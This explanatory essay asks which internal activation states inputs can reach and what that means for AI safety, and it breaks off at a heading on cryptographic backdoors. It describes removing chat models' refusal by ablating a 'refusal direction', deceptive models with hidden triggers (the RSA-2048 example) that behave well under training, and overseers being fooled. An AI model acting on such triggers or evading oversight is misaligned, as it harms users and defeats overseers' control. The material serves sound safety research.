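# Which internal activation states of a neural network inputs can actually reach

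## Activations, inputs and what "reachable" means

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the lists between input and output are the network's activations, or internal states. Normally these depend only on the input. But anyone with a copy of the network can pause it partway, replace the numbers and let it continue. Safety researchers routinely do this, for instance to make a chat model stop refusing dangerous requests. It is less clear what such a failure means for people who can only type to the model, because inputs can produce only some of the states that a researcher can write in. The states that inputs can produce make up the reachable set, and researchers disagree about whether a network has to be safe outside it.

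### Layers and a toy network

In the simplest kind of network, which Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, take as their standard case, each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the others alone. Liu and colleagues survey methods of verification, that is, of proving that every input in a permitted set X leads to an acceptable output. They define the reachable set of outputs as everything the network yields as its input ranges over X. The same definition works one layer at a time. Write f(x) for the activations at some chosen layer when the input is x, and the reachable set at that layer is

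R(X) = { f(x) : x in X },

which mathematicians call the image of X under f. An input that produces a given state is a preimage of it. States outside the reachable set have no preimage in X.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show what hangs on this. Its input is one number x, and the permitted inputs run from 0 to 1. The hidden units are

h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(1 − x),

and the network fails, by stipulation, when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5. For a permitted input neither ReLU has anything to cut off, so the state is (x, 1 − x) and the sum is always 1. The reachable set is a line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and no failure lies on it.

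Adding 0.6 to h1 by hand raises the sum to 1.6 for every allowed x, so the network always fails. The guarantee also depends on the limit on x, because allowing the input x = 2 gives the state (2, 0), whose sum of 2 makes the network fail without any change to its internals.

These two failures differ. Starting from x = 0.5, the edit produces the state (1.1, 0.5), which no real number x can produce, because h2 = 0.5 only when x = 0.5, and then h1 is also 0.5. Starting from x = 1, the same edit produces (1.6, 0), which is exactly the state that the input 1.6 produces. So whether an edited state has a preimage can depend on the input the edit is applied to, as well as on which inputs are permitted.

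In verification, the reason to look beyond the reachable set is that finding the exact set often takes a lot of computation. A faster method might bound each hidden unit separately. In the toy network each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so this method would conclude that the state lies somewhere in a square. The square contains (1, 1), where the sum is 2, so the method would report a possible failure in a network that never fails. Liu and colleagues call such methods sound but incomplete, meaning that a property holds whenever they report that it does, but some of the failures they report cannot happen.

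### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A language model takes text as its input. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its embedding, a vector stored in a table. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of them that most work on activations now uses. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Every layer adds to it twice. With h_i for the vector at position i,

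h_i ← h_i + Attention(h_1, …, h_i), then h_i ← h_i + MLP(h_i).

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. The residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and whatever the layers have added so far. A vector inserted at one layer therefore stays in the sum for later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues say the residual stream vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

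The permitted inputs to a language model are prompts, which are sequences of tokens up to some maximum length, the context window. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^50 prompts of ten tokens, but the total number of prompts is still finite. The activation space is a continuum, so the reachable set consists of separate points rather than an unbroken line like the toy network's. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call the rest of the space "holes". A particular user may be able to reach even fewer points, because chat models wrap the user's words in a template of fixed tokens and often add instructions from the developer.

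### Steering, ablation and soft prompts

The two edits that matter most here are simple to write down. Activation steering adds a chosen vector v to the activation, with a strength λ:

h′ = h + λv.

A negative λ pushes the other way. Directional ablation takes a vector r of length one and removes from the activation its projection on r, so that only the part at right angles to r remains:

h′ = h − (r · h) r.

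The toy edit was steering with v = (1, 0) and λ = 0.6. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues steered real chat models. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group at a given layer and token position, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a refusal direction. When they added this direction at the layer it came from, at all token positions, models refused harmless requests; one declined to list the health benefits of yoga. When they ablated it at every layer and position, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply. They report these results for 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Each model may have more than one such direction, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes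 a separate one for each set of prompts in its tests.

Nothing in either formula keeps h′ within the reachable set. In the toy network, ablating the direction (1, 0) turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0, 0.5), which again no x produces. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that ablation does not guarantee that the new vector is meaningful in activation space, and one model in that study, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after ablation. The effects of steering at every position also compound, because attention at each later position uses vectors that the edit has already changed.

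Soft prompts are an intermediate case between typing an input and editing activations. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced them as a way to adapt a model to a task by training few parameters. An ordinary prompt selects vectors from the embedding table. A soft prompt is a short run of vectors whose values are unrestricted, placed before the embedded text and tuned by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. For an 11-billion-parameter model, five such vectors came to 20,480 adjustable numbers. Lester and colleagues contrast this with prefix tuning, an earlier method that sets activations at every layer. With a soft prompt, the model computes everything above the embeddings without edits. Using one is therefore more like setting x = 2 than adding 0.6 to h1, because it leaves the network intact but expands the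 set of inputs to include ones nobody can type. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a common type of network block can produce any output vector from continuous inputs.

### One vector or the whole array

"State" is ambiguous in a transformer because a run over T tokens produces one vector per position at every layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) uses one symbol for the vector at position t and another for the matrix of all T vectors at a layer. Some results concern less than a single residual-stream vector. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compares the output of one attention head, one of several parallel units within an attention layer. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions and with the surrounding states held fixed, changing the vector of one existing token can exactly reproduce the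 output that an extra prompt token would have caused. They do not claim that this equivalence holds across a full model.

How we define "state" can settle, without an experiment, whether a state is reachable. Suppose a state is one vector at one position, and we steer prompt A by adding prompt B's activation minus prompt A's. The edited state is reachable by construction, because prompt B produces it, but this doesn't establish whether the activation at the next position is reachable.

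Suppose instead that "state" means the entire array, from the embeddings up, and that the edit starts at layer 10. The layers below still hold the original prompt's values. If no two tokens share an embedding, the bottom row uniquely identifies that prompt, so no other prompt can produce the array. The original prompt can't produce it either, because without the edit it gives different values at layer 10. Every non-zero edit above the embeddings is therefore unreachable, for reasons unrelated to safety. The useful comparison covers more than a single vector but less than the entire array. Mishra and colleagues compare activations at the layer where they steer, over all token positions. By default, "state" means a single vector at one layer and position, and any broader meaning has to be specified.

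### Four questions about one state

One test of an edited activation state is whether any permitted input produces exactly that state. Permitted text inputs reach only a finite set of points in a continuous space, so an edit chosen without regard to those points will almost always miss them all. We should therefore expect both harmless and dangerous edits to fail this test.

A weaker condition is that some input comes close to the edited state. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of this for a model's outputs, where a value counts as reached if some input gets within a margin γ of it. With γ = 0.05, for example, any output between 0.28 and 0.38 counts as reaching 0.33. For activations, the corresponding condition is that the distance between f(x) and the edited state is at most some tolerance ε. The answer depends on the measure of distance and the tolerance,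 so both need stating. In the toy network, the edited state (1.1, 0.5) is about 0.42 from the nearest reachable state, (0.8, 0.2), so it is approximately reachable with ε = 0.5 but not with ε = 0.3, even though no permitted input fails in either case. How much to worry depends on the distance from the reachable set to the nearest failure, which is about 0.35 in the toy network. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness in language models to future work.

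An input may make the network behave as the edited network did even though its activations are quite different, as x = 2 does in the toy case. The behaviour is then behaviourally reachable even if the state is not. Mishra and colleagues filled a small Llama model's prompt with up to 64 demonstrations of harmful requests being answered, and measured how far its activations lay from those of the same model under refusal steering. As they added demonstrations, the attack succeeded more often and the activations moved further from the steered ones. Conversely, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) starts from the premise that interventions with the same effect on behaviour need not share an internal representation, so a steering vector that works may or may not recreate an activation that the model uses naturally. Only an exact match at every position of a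 layer guarantees the same behaviour from there on (given the same way of choosing tokens), because the later layers compute only from that layer's activations.

Finally, an input may exist without anyone being able to find it. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the engineering of steering systems to a desired state, and applied it to the outputs of language models. They searched for short prompts that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. With ten tokens or fewer, they succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the word that actually came next in a Wikipedia passage. A few targets went from least likely to most likely with four tokens or fewer. The models were small by present standards, and the target was a single token. More importantly, as Bhargava and colleagues say,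 this kind of search gives only a lower bound on the reachable set, because failing to find a prompt does not prove that none exists.

Sampling has the same weakness, and its extent can be calculated. Cheng and colleagues prove how many random prompts a tester needs to see every outcome whose probability is at least p. With ten possible outcomes and 95% confidence, their formula gives 528 prompts for p = 1% and about 5.3 million for p = one in a million. The guarantee does not cover outcomes rarer than p.

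Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from confusing the four questions. Mishra and colleagues prove that, with probability one, steering leads to states that no prompt produces. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched for strings of tokens whose activations match those of a steered model, and concluded that a steering vector's behaviour is "reachable from the input", apart from a remaining error that depends on the concept. Both can be right, because the proof is about exact states, while Akar's result is about approximate matches, similar behaviour and what one search could find. That search worked almost perfectly for making a model answer in German but only partly for making it comply with harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues themselves confuse states with behaviour when they write that "steered model behavior is not exhibited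 by any real prompt". Their theorem does not show this, and their own experiment with demonstrations is evidence against it, at least when the behaviour is failing to refuse.

### Three positions

What, then, should count as safe? Three answers compete.

1. Safety must hold over every internal state, or at least every state within some bound, whether or not an input is known to produce it; this is the thought behind relaxed adversarial training, which gives the adversary more freedom than real inputs allow, and the toy network fails the test.
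2. Safety must hold only over the states that some permitted input produces, in which case the toy network passes for as long as x really does stay between 0 and 1.
3. Safety must hold only over the states for which somebody, with the access and computing power they actually have, can construct an input, so that a network which failed at a single unguessable value of x would pass as well.

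## The case for safety over all internal states

Suppose a language model searches everything it reads for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. It does something catastrophic if it finds them and behaves well otherwise. The model can check the condition with a single multiplication, but a tester who wants to trigger it has to factor the number. Nobody had done that when Evan Hubinger discussed the example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Without the factors, even a tester who fully understood the rule could not write a prompt that triggers it. But somebody may publish the factors one day, and then any user could paste them in.

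The factors exist and would fit easily into a context window, so the state they produce is reachable, but nobody can find it yet. People can therefore want safety over all internal states without believing that unreachable states are dangerous in themselves. They want to rule out failures on real inputs but cannot try every input, so they look for a larger set of situations that is easier to search.

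RSA-2048 is one of many triggers that are easier to check than to produce. Hubinger also suggests a model that misbehaves once the year is 2030. A tester can type that date today, but can't write the news that would accompany it. He also describes a model that misbehaves only when given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. In that case, the tester doesn't know whether a triggering input exists. A more natural trigger would be good evidence that nobody is overseeing the model any longer. Testers can fake such evidence, but a capable model may be better at spotting fakes than testers are at making them.

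A model could learn such a rule without anyone intending it. Hubinger worries about a deceptive model, which has learned what its trainers reward but has a different goal, and behaves well during training to avoid being changed. Such a model would have a reason to look for differences between training and deployment, and a condition that testers cannot fake would be very useful to it. His argument treats such models as a possibility to guard against, and whether training produces them is a separate question.

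Ordinary testing gives little protection. Hubinger works out what a clean record is worth in the best case, where test and deployment inputs are independent draws from the same distribution and the tester begins with no opinion about the failure rate. After n clean tests, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is

m / (m + n + 1).

A million clean tests thus leave about a 1% chance of a failure in the next 10,000 uses, and about a 50% chance in the next million. If serious harm takes two failures, his rough approximation lowers the 1% chance to 0.01%. These estimates don't apply to the RSA-2048 model, because its inputs in deployment may include the factors and its test inputs do not. Even a billion clean tests would not show what it does when given the factors.

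### Pseudo-inputs and the acceptability check

Christiano's remedy is to make the adversary's job easier. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly, and the developer trains the model to do better on them. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary may describe a situation, which Christiano calls a pseudo-input, without producing an input that fits it. For example, anyone can write the pseudo-input "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without factoring the number. Hubinger treats a pseudo-input as a condition α that is true of some inputs and false of others.

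Christiano sets two competing requirements for the set of pseudo-inputs. If the model behaves unacceptably on any of them, the adversary should find it easy to specify one. The model should also find it easy enough to behave acceptably on all of them. He would therefore exclude a description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", since every model fails on that by definition.

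Acceptable behaviour is a much lower standard than good performance. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. Christiano hopes that a model is good enough if it always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and that requiring acceptable behaviour does not make a hard task much harder. Requiring safety over all internal states is then less demanding than it sounds, because a model could produce nonsense in an absurd internal state and still pass, as long as the nonsense was harmless.

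Hubinger's first version of the procedure uses an overseer stronger than the model, whom he mostly imagines as a human who can consult the model. The overseer picks the pseudo-input on which the model is most likely to act unacceptably, then judges whether it would. If so, the model is penalized in training.

A yes-or-no penalty treats a far-fetched situation like a common one, so Hubinger replaces it with an estimate of risk. Write "bad" for unacceptable behaviour, and take all probabilities over the inputs the model will meet in deployment. Then

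P(bad) ≈ the largest value, over all pseudo-inputs α, of P(α) × P(bad | α).

Suppose one deployment input in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the model misbehaves on 99% of those. The product of these probabilities is 0.99 in a million, or about 990 failures in a billion prompts. The adversary proposes the condition, α, and the overseer estimates both probabilities. When α depends on unproved mathematics, ordinary probabilities are hard to define, so Hubinger suggests asking for the fair price of a bet that pays out if α holds and the model misbehaves, and is refunded if α is false.

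The product is the probability that α holds and the model misbehaves, so with correct estimates it can understate the risk but never overstate it. If a model has a hundred unrelated triggers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, an adversary who names only one will report about a hundredth of the risk. The product is exact when α covers every input on which the model misbehaves. The adversary could guarantee this by proposing "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably" as its α, but Hubinger points out that the overseer would then have to do all the work of estimating the risk.

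### The Surgeon

Because a model can't be run on a description, Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed a form of relaxed adversarial training in which the adversary changes the activations directly. He calls the model being trained the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon.

1. The Agent reads an input x and computes an internal state s and an output.
2. The Surgeon, which sees all three, looks for a change δs such that the output computed from s + δs scores badly on the training loss.
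3. Training adjusts the Agent so that it does better from s + δs, treating the change as fixed.

The Surgeon might push each activation in the direction that raises the loss fastest, or try random changes and keep the damaging ones. Jermyn wants it to be simple, because a clever Surgeon might have aims of its own and teach the Agent to serve them. It would be more like a fuzzer (a program that feeds other software malformed data to see what breaks) than a second large model.

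Requiring safety over all internal states helps with the RSA-2048 model because training can elicit the misbehavior without anyone factoring the number. Somewhere between the part that checks the multiplication and the part that misbehaves, the model must carry the information that the check succeeded. Jermyn imagines this as a switch. The Surgeon flips it while the Agent reads an ordinary prompt, the Agent misbehaves, and training can correct the misbehavior. Jermyn compares the Surgeon's edits to intrusive thoughts, harmful thoughts that arrive for no reason and that the Agent can learn not to act on. His post contains no experiments, though other researchers have since run them.

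### The superset argument

There is a stronger argument for testing internal states, and it needs no guess about switches. With f(x) and R(X) as before, let g be the part of the network above the chosen layer, and S the set of states the tester may write in. Suppose that

1. S contains the whole reachable set R(X), and
2. g(s) is acceptable for every s in S.

Then g(f(x)) is acceptable for every permitted x, because f(x) is always in S. The tester doesn't need to find an input, know which states in S are reachable, or anticipate the trigger. If the premises hold, the factors of RSA-2048 can't trigger an unacceptable output, and neither can any other trigger that fits in a permitted prompt.

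The toy network with two hidden units shows that this can work. If S contains all states within 0.3 of the line segment that the network's inputs produce, then every state in S is safe, because the nearest failure is about 0.35 from the segment. It follows that every input is safe. If S is instead the square that comes from bounding each unit separately, the false alarm at (1, 1) returns, so a failure in S doesn't prove that any input fails.

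For a transformer, S has to cover the activations at all token positions of a layer together, since attention in later layers reads all of them. S is therefore enormous, which makes the second premise hard to establish. Jermyn's training can show only that the Surgeon stopped finding damaging edits, not that none exist. Testing on inputs has the same limit, so the case depends on the search over states being much easier than the search over inputs. Zeyu Qin, a commenter on Jermyn's post, doubted that it is. For the RSA-2048 model Qin is probably wrong, because flipping a switch inside the network must be easier than factoring a 617-digit number. But gradients can't guide a Surgeon to a switch that has no effect below some threshold, because small changes there don't raise the loss.

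### Does the relaxed set contain the trigger?

The first premise is easy to satisfy with pseudo-inputs, because the adversary can name any condition it can think of. It is harder to satisfy with activations. For example, we would have to show the RSA-2048 model the factors to learn what its activations look like when it has found them.

Jermyn's limits on the Surgeon make the difficulty worse. He suggests that it might change no more than about 10% of the activations in a layer, by modest amounts (adding 5 to a neuron is fine, adding a billion is not), and should leave the last few layers alone. A permitted edit can reproduce a record of "factors found" stored in a handful of neurons, but not one stored as a pattern across a third of the layer. In the second case, the trigger state lies outside S, so the superset argument doesn't cover it. The argument wouldn't cover a switch in the last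 few layers either, although Jermyn thinks interpretability tools could monitor a region that small, provided it does not grow with the model.

The Surgeon doesn't strictly need the trigger state. Training can penalise the same misbehaviour after any edit that sets it off, whether or not an input could produce the edited state. This is a sensible way to search for hidden behaviour, but it gives up the guarantee, because training may teach the Agent to behave well in the edited state without changing how it behaves in the trigger state.

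Jermyn admits that a model might scramble its internal calculations so thoroughly that no permitted edit controls them. He considers this unlikely in models that aren't trying to deceive anyone, but the method is meant for models that are. He therefore proposes starting early, before deception becomes robust. He has a "weak suspicion" that deception first appears as a small circuit that detects training, connected to a switch the Surgeon can find. He thinks the method cannot fix a model that is already robustly deceptive.

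Another commenter, Jozdien, asked whether the training might itself cause the scrambling, even in an honest model. In reply, scasper said that a model could do this actively only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them, which is hard. But Jozdien's worry doesn't depend on deliberate concealment. A model with no harmful switch and a model whose switch the Surgeon cannot find get equally good scores, so gradient descent does not by itself favor the honest one.

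### Can anyone judge what the model would do?

Hubinger's version includes the trigger in its set, so at the next step the overseer must estimate how the model would behave on inputs containing the factors of RSA-2048, without having any such inputs to try. Hubinger gives two reasons for hope. First, the overseer only has to judge whether the model would behave unacceptably on those inputs. Second, a condition should affect the model's behaviour only if the model knows about it or can test for it, and an overseer that includes the model should be able to recognise any such condition too.

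An overseer built from a deceptive model may also deceive. Hubinger suggests building the overseer from an earlier, trusted version of the model, using it to search later versions for the point where unacceptable behaviour began, and retraining from just before that point. This works only if the model can't learn to fool its overseer between inspections.

The proposal then depends on how well the overseer understands the model's workings. Hubinger wants the overseer to be uncertain by default, so that an opaque model fails. This makes it hard for bad models to pass, but also for good ones, so training must be able to find a model that is acceptable, competitive and transparent enough for the overseer to tell that it is acceptable. He regards this as the most critical condition, and says the proposal has little chance if no such transparency method exists. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*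 describes a related aim of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is to use the learned algorithm itself, rather than samples of inputs and outputs, to infer how often rare, unacceptable behaviour will occur. ARC says this still requires, among other things, estimators that work from a network's weights and a way to handle realistic inputs, such as those ChatGPT receives, instead of random bits.

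With the Surgeon, the tester runs the edited model and reads the output, but the output can be hard to judge because an edit can change how the model represents its situation. Suppose a child asks about a drug dose, and the edit makes the model represent the child as a nurse. An answer suited to a nurse then fits the situation the model represents but is wrong for the prompt. Jermyn's loss counts that answer as a failure, so training pushes the model to rely less on its representation of who is asking, even though that representation is usually correct.

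### An adversary that always wins

The usual objection is that an adversary with access to the internals is too strong. If the model must never write the word "kill", the Surgeon can always win by pushing the final layer towards that word. Jermyn raises this example himself and accepts that a sufficiently free Surgeon beats even a very safe Agent. Training against some of the Surgeon's edits would also penalize useful abilities. A model that warns people about fraud has to predict what a fraudster would say next, and an edit that sends this prediction straight to the output makes the model talk like a fraudster. Training against such edits may weaken the prediction, or use effort on a state that no conversation would ever produce.

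Jermyn responds by limiting where, how widely and how far the Surgeon may push activations. He would find the right limits by experimenting on small models, where the Agent always loses if the limits are too loose, and relax them as the Agent improves. This keeps the training useful, but the limits are chosen for how well training goes, and nothing in the procedure ensures that they contain every reachable state. An Agent that withstands every permitted edit has passed a demanding test, but this doesn't establish that it is safe on all inputs.

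Another reply, based on Hubinger's risk estimate, is to let the adversary propose anything and discount what is implausible. A pseudo-input that will almost never come true has a small P(α), so the model is penalized little for failing on it. The model then doesn't have to prepare for nonsense, but RSA-2048 still counts in proportion to the chance that somebody factors it. The overseer needs a good model of deployment to do this, and Hubinger notes that the same knowledge could help a deceptive model choose when to act. His discount also applies only to described situations. To discount the Surgeon's edits in the same way, someone would have to estimate how likely an activation vector is to arise in use, which requires knowing a good deal about which activations real inputs produce.

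## The case for counting only reachable states

A program that asks for a password before opening a file will open it for anyone who attaches a debugger and skips the check. Nobody calls the program defective for that reason, because a user at the password prompt has no debugger. The same reasoning applies to a neural network whose users can only send it inputs. A harmful state that no input produces never occurs in use, so it harms nobody.

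The output for an input x is again g(f(x)), where f(x) is the activation state at a layer across all token positions. If a developer replaces g with a function g′ that differs from g only on states outside the reachable set R(X), every permitted input still gives the same output. Users therefore can't tell the two systems apart, and the probability of harm in deployment is the same for both. A safety standard that passes one and fails the other is measuring something other than the risk to users.

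Mishra and colleagues make this argument about chat models. They compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by outside stimulation, and warn against treating successful steering as evidence that prompts could do the same. The argument depends on what users can do. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can steer it, and Mishra and colleagues accept that steering is then a real threat. If a developer deploys a model with a steering vector always on, the steered model's reachable set is the one that matters.

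One of their experiments shows how much the two standards can differ. They tested 572 harmful requests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A text attack that forces the reply to begin with a compliant word succeeded 92.8% of the time, and steering succeeded 99% of the time. On a version of the model trained with latent adversarial training, the text attack never succeeded, but steering still succeeded 91% of the time. The training achieved little if safety must hold over all internal states, but it may have achieved a great deal if only reachable states count. However, the failure of one attack is weak evidence about other prompts, and the scoring was crude because it relied on matching strings in the replies.

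### What the wider standard costs

Every network that is safe over all internal states is also safe over the reachable ones, so requiring safety over all states leaves developers with fewer networks to choose from. The best of these can't perform better than the best network that is safe over reachable states, and it may perform worse. We can't tell from this argument how much worse, and the difference could be zero.

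Training against those edits could harm the model that warns people about fraud, or the one that mistakes a child for a nurse, by weakening a prediction or representation it needs. If no prompt can cause the same error, any harm from the training comes from preventing a failure that no user will ever see. A failure that some prompt can cause is reachable, so both standards count it.

### How verification handles unreachable states

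Formal verification is meant to establish how a network behaves on its inputs, but its methods often include internal states that no input can reach. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, bounds each unit separately, so it doesn't account for both units in the toy network depending on the same x. This causes the false alarm at (1, 1), a state that would require x to be 1 and 0 at once.

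A better method keeps that link by writing each unit as a formula in x. The sum is then x + (1 − x), which is always 1, so the false alarm disappears.

When a ReLU does cut off negative values, its graph has a bend, and the verifier can enclose the graph between straight lines. This is a linear relaxation. Suppose the permitted inputs run from −0.4 to 1.4. The upper line for each unit joins the two ends of its graph, which gives

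h1 ≤ (7/9)(x + 0.4) and h2 ≤ (7/9)(1.4 − x).

Adding these gives h1 + h2 ≤ (7/9)(1.8) = 1.4, so the network is safe on this wider range too. Intervals would give an upper limit of 2.8. The relaxation still includes some unreachable states, such as (0.7, 0.7), but none of them fails.

Star sets keep the link geometrically. A star set consists of a starting point plus multiples of fixed vectors, with linear limits on the multiples. For the original toy network, the star

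(0, 1) + a(1, −1), with a between 0 and 1,

is exactly the reachable set. When a ReLU's bend falls inside a star, the verifier can split the star in two, with one piece for inputs that leave the unit on and another for inputs that turn it off. The result stays exact, but n such units may produce up to 2^n pieces. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe, therefore starts with a loose approximation and tries tighter ones only when it can't prove the property.

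All these methods rely on the superset argument, so a failure inside the larger set is only a reason to tighten the bound or look for an input that produces it. The competition follows the same logic by requiring a tool that claims to have found a failure to supply the input, which the organisers then run through the network. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

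The organisers' 2026 rules also require the input to satisfy the limits exactly. Earlier competitions tolerated inputs slightly outside them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this tolerance changes the problem. One tool could prove a network safe within the limits while another found a failure just outside them, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, x = 1.6 does not refute a claim about the toy network for x between 0 and 1.

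### What verifiers can manage

The 2025 and 2026 competitions both included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2026, a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxations with splitting into cases, proved all 18 properties the organisers set for it. Some properties allowed changes to a single pixel, and others to every pixel.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The 2026 competition also included two vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. The task was to prove that their classification of an image stays correct when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255. The designers had removed images that a basic method could easily settle. With 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN succeeded on 123 of the remaining 200. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the organisers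 penalised it for ten answers on other benchmarks. Even a correct proof here covers only small changes to one image.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a related method to GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method lets the embedded input vary within a small radius and tries to bound the effect on the next-token prediction. At a radius of 0.002, it succeeded for 27 of 50 samples with one safety margin and 20 with a more cautious one. Sampling found no wrong bounds with the cautious margin, but this does not prove that the margin is always large enough. A region this small probably contains no other prompt, so the method tests stability around one known prompt, whereas a safety guarantee would have to cover all permitted prompts. The largest chat model in Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiments is also more than 500 times the size of GPT-2.

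### Pathways that inputs leave dormant

Interpretability researchers have a separate reason to distrust edited states, because an edit can work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in activation patching. In this technique, a researcher stores an activation from a model's run on one prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and inserts it while the model processes another, such as "The Colosseum is in". If the model outputs "Paris", the activation seems to carry the Eiffel Tower's location.

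Subspace patching replaces only part of the activation. With a direction v of length one, and p_A and p_B for the projections of the two prompts' activations on v, the patched activation is

h_B + (p_A − p_B)v.

Makelov and colleagues build a misleading v from two perpendicular directions. The value along the first, which they call disconnected, differs between the prompts but doesn't affect anything later in the model. The value along the second, which they call dormant, can change the output but is the same on both prompts.

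A two-number example shows the effect. Let the first number be the disconnected component and the second the dormant one, and suppose that the output depends only on the second. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0), so both produce the same output. Now patch prompt B along v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2, their difference is √2, and the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

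The partial edit raises the dormant component from 0 to 1, which changes the output, even though neither prompt activates that component. Copying A's whole activation into B would have left the component at 0 and the output unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where a model has to work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. They used gradient descent to search for directions that changed the model's predictions, and found one in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, even though earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Such a search can select a direction even if the model doesn't normally use it, because the only criterion is the effect on predictions. Steering vectors found by a similar search have the same problem, and may push the model into states far from any that ordinary inputs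 produce.

Makelov and colleagues state some of the objection's limits. In the same task, they also found a direction that the model does use, and they confirmed its role with further experiments. They don't conclude that subspace patching is useless. They argue that the residual stream, where most steering takes place, is less prone to the illusion than the inside of an MLP layer. The layer's output matrix maps many directions in its hidden activations to zero, which makes disconnected directions easy to find there.

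They also consider that the two parts of an apparently dormant component might both carry the information and normally cancel out. The edit would then reveal a real mechanism by disrupting this cancellation. They accept that this can happen, but find it implausible that it happens in every MLP layer where the illusion could arise.

A more serious difficulty for safety is that a direction is dormant only relative to the prompts a researcher compares, and another prompt may activate it. In the model that misbehaves when it reads the factors of RSA-2048, the switch would have the same value on every prompt anyone has tried, so it would look dormant even though it could control the output. Dormancy in a sample of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a state is unreachable, especially when the model may have a hidden trigger.

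### The reachable set is unknown

The toy network's reachable set can be written on one line, but nobody can write down the reachable set of a large language model. A computer testing a billion billion prompts per second would need about 3 × 10^24 years just to run the 10^50 possible ten-token prompts.

Suppose an edit to a model's activations makes it give dangerous instructions. Before dismissing the failure as unreachable, the developer needs to know whether any reachable state close to the edited one also fails. The theorem that steered states almost surely have no exact preimage doesn't settle this, because it would still apply if the edited state differed from a reachable one by only a billionth. A small enough change in activations usually leaves the behaviour as it was, so the reachable state could be just as dangerous. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that there are too many possible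 prompts to show by experiment that no suitable one exists.

The developer has to use a bound or a search instead. A bound covers every reachable state but usually includes unreachable ones as well. If the developer treats every failure inside the bound as a defect, the standard becomes safety over a set of internal states, which brings false alarms and may reduce capability. A search can miss reachable failures because it counts only those for which somebody has found an input. The RSA-2048 model would pass a search, although it is unsafe under the reachable-state standard because the factors fit in a prompt. A tight enough bound over all prompts could rule out such a trigger, but no existing verifier can compute one for a large language model.

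## States that can be reached but not found

Security engineers rarely require proof that no bad state is reachable. An encrypted disk, for example, opens for anyone who enters the right key. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion billion guesses per second would take about ten trillion years, so we call the disk secure even though the right key exists. Under the third position, the same standard applies to neural networks, so a bad state counts only if someone can construct an input for it in practice.

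On this view, the model that misbehaves when it reads the factors of RSA-2048 is safe until somebody factors the number. Developers reason roughly this way when they pay people to attack a model and are reassured by many failed attacks. This reasoning assumes that nobody outside knows more than the testers, but someone may know how to trigger a network's bad states, just as the owner of an encrypted disk knows its key. Cryptographers have worked out how to build networks with bad states that one party can produce at will but no tester can produce in a feasible amount of time.

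### A check that only the key holder can pass

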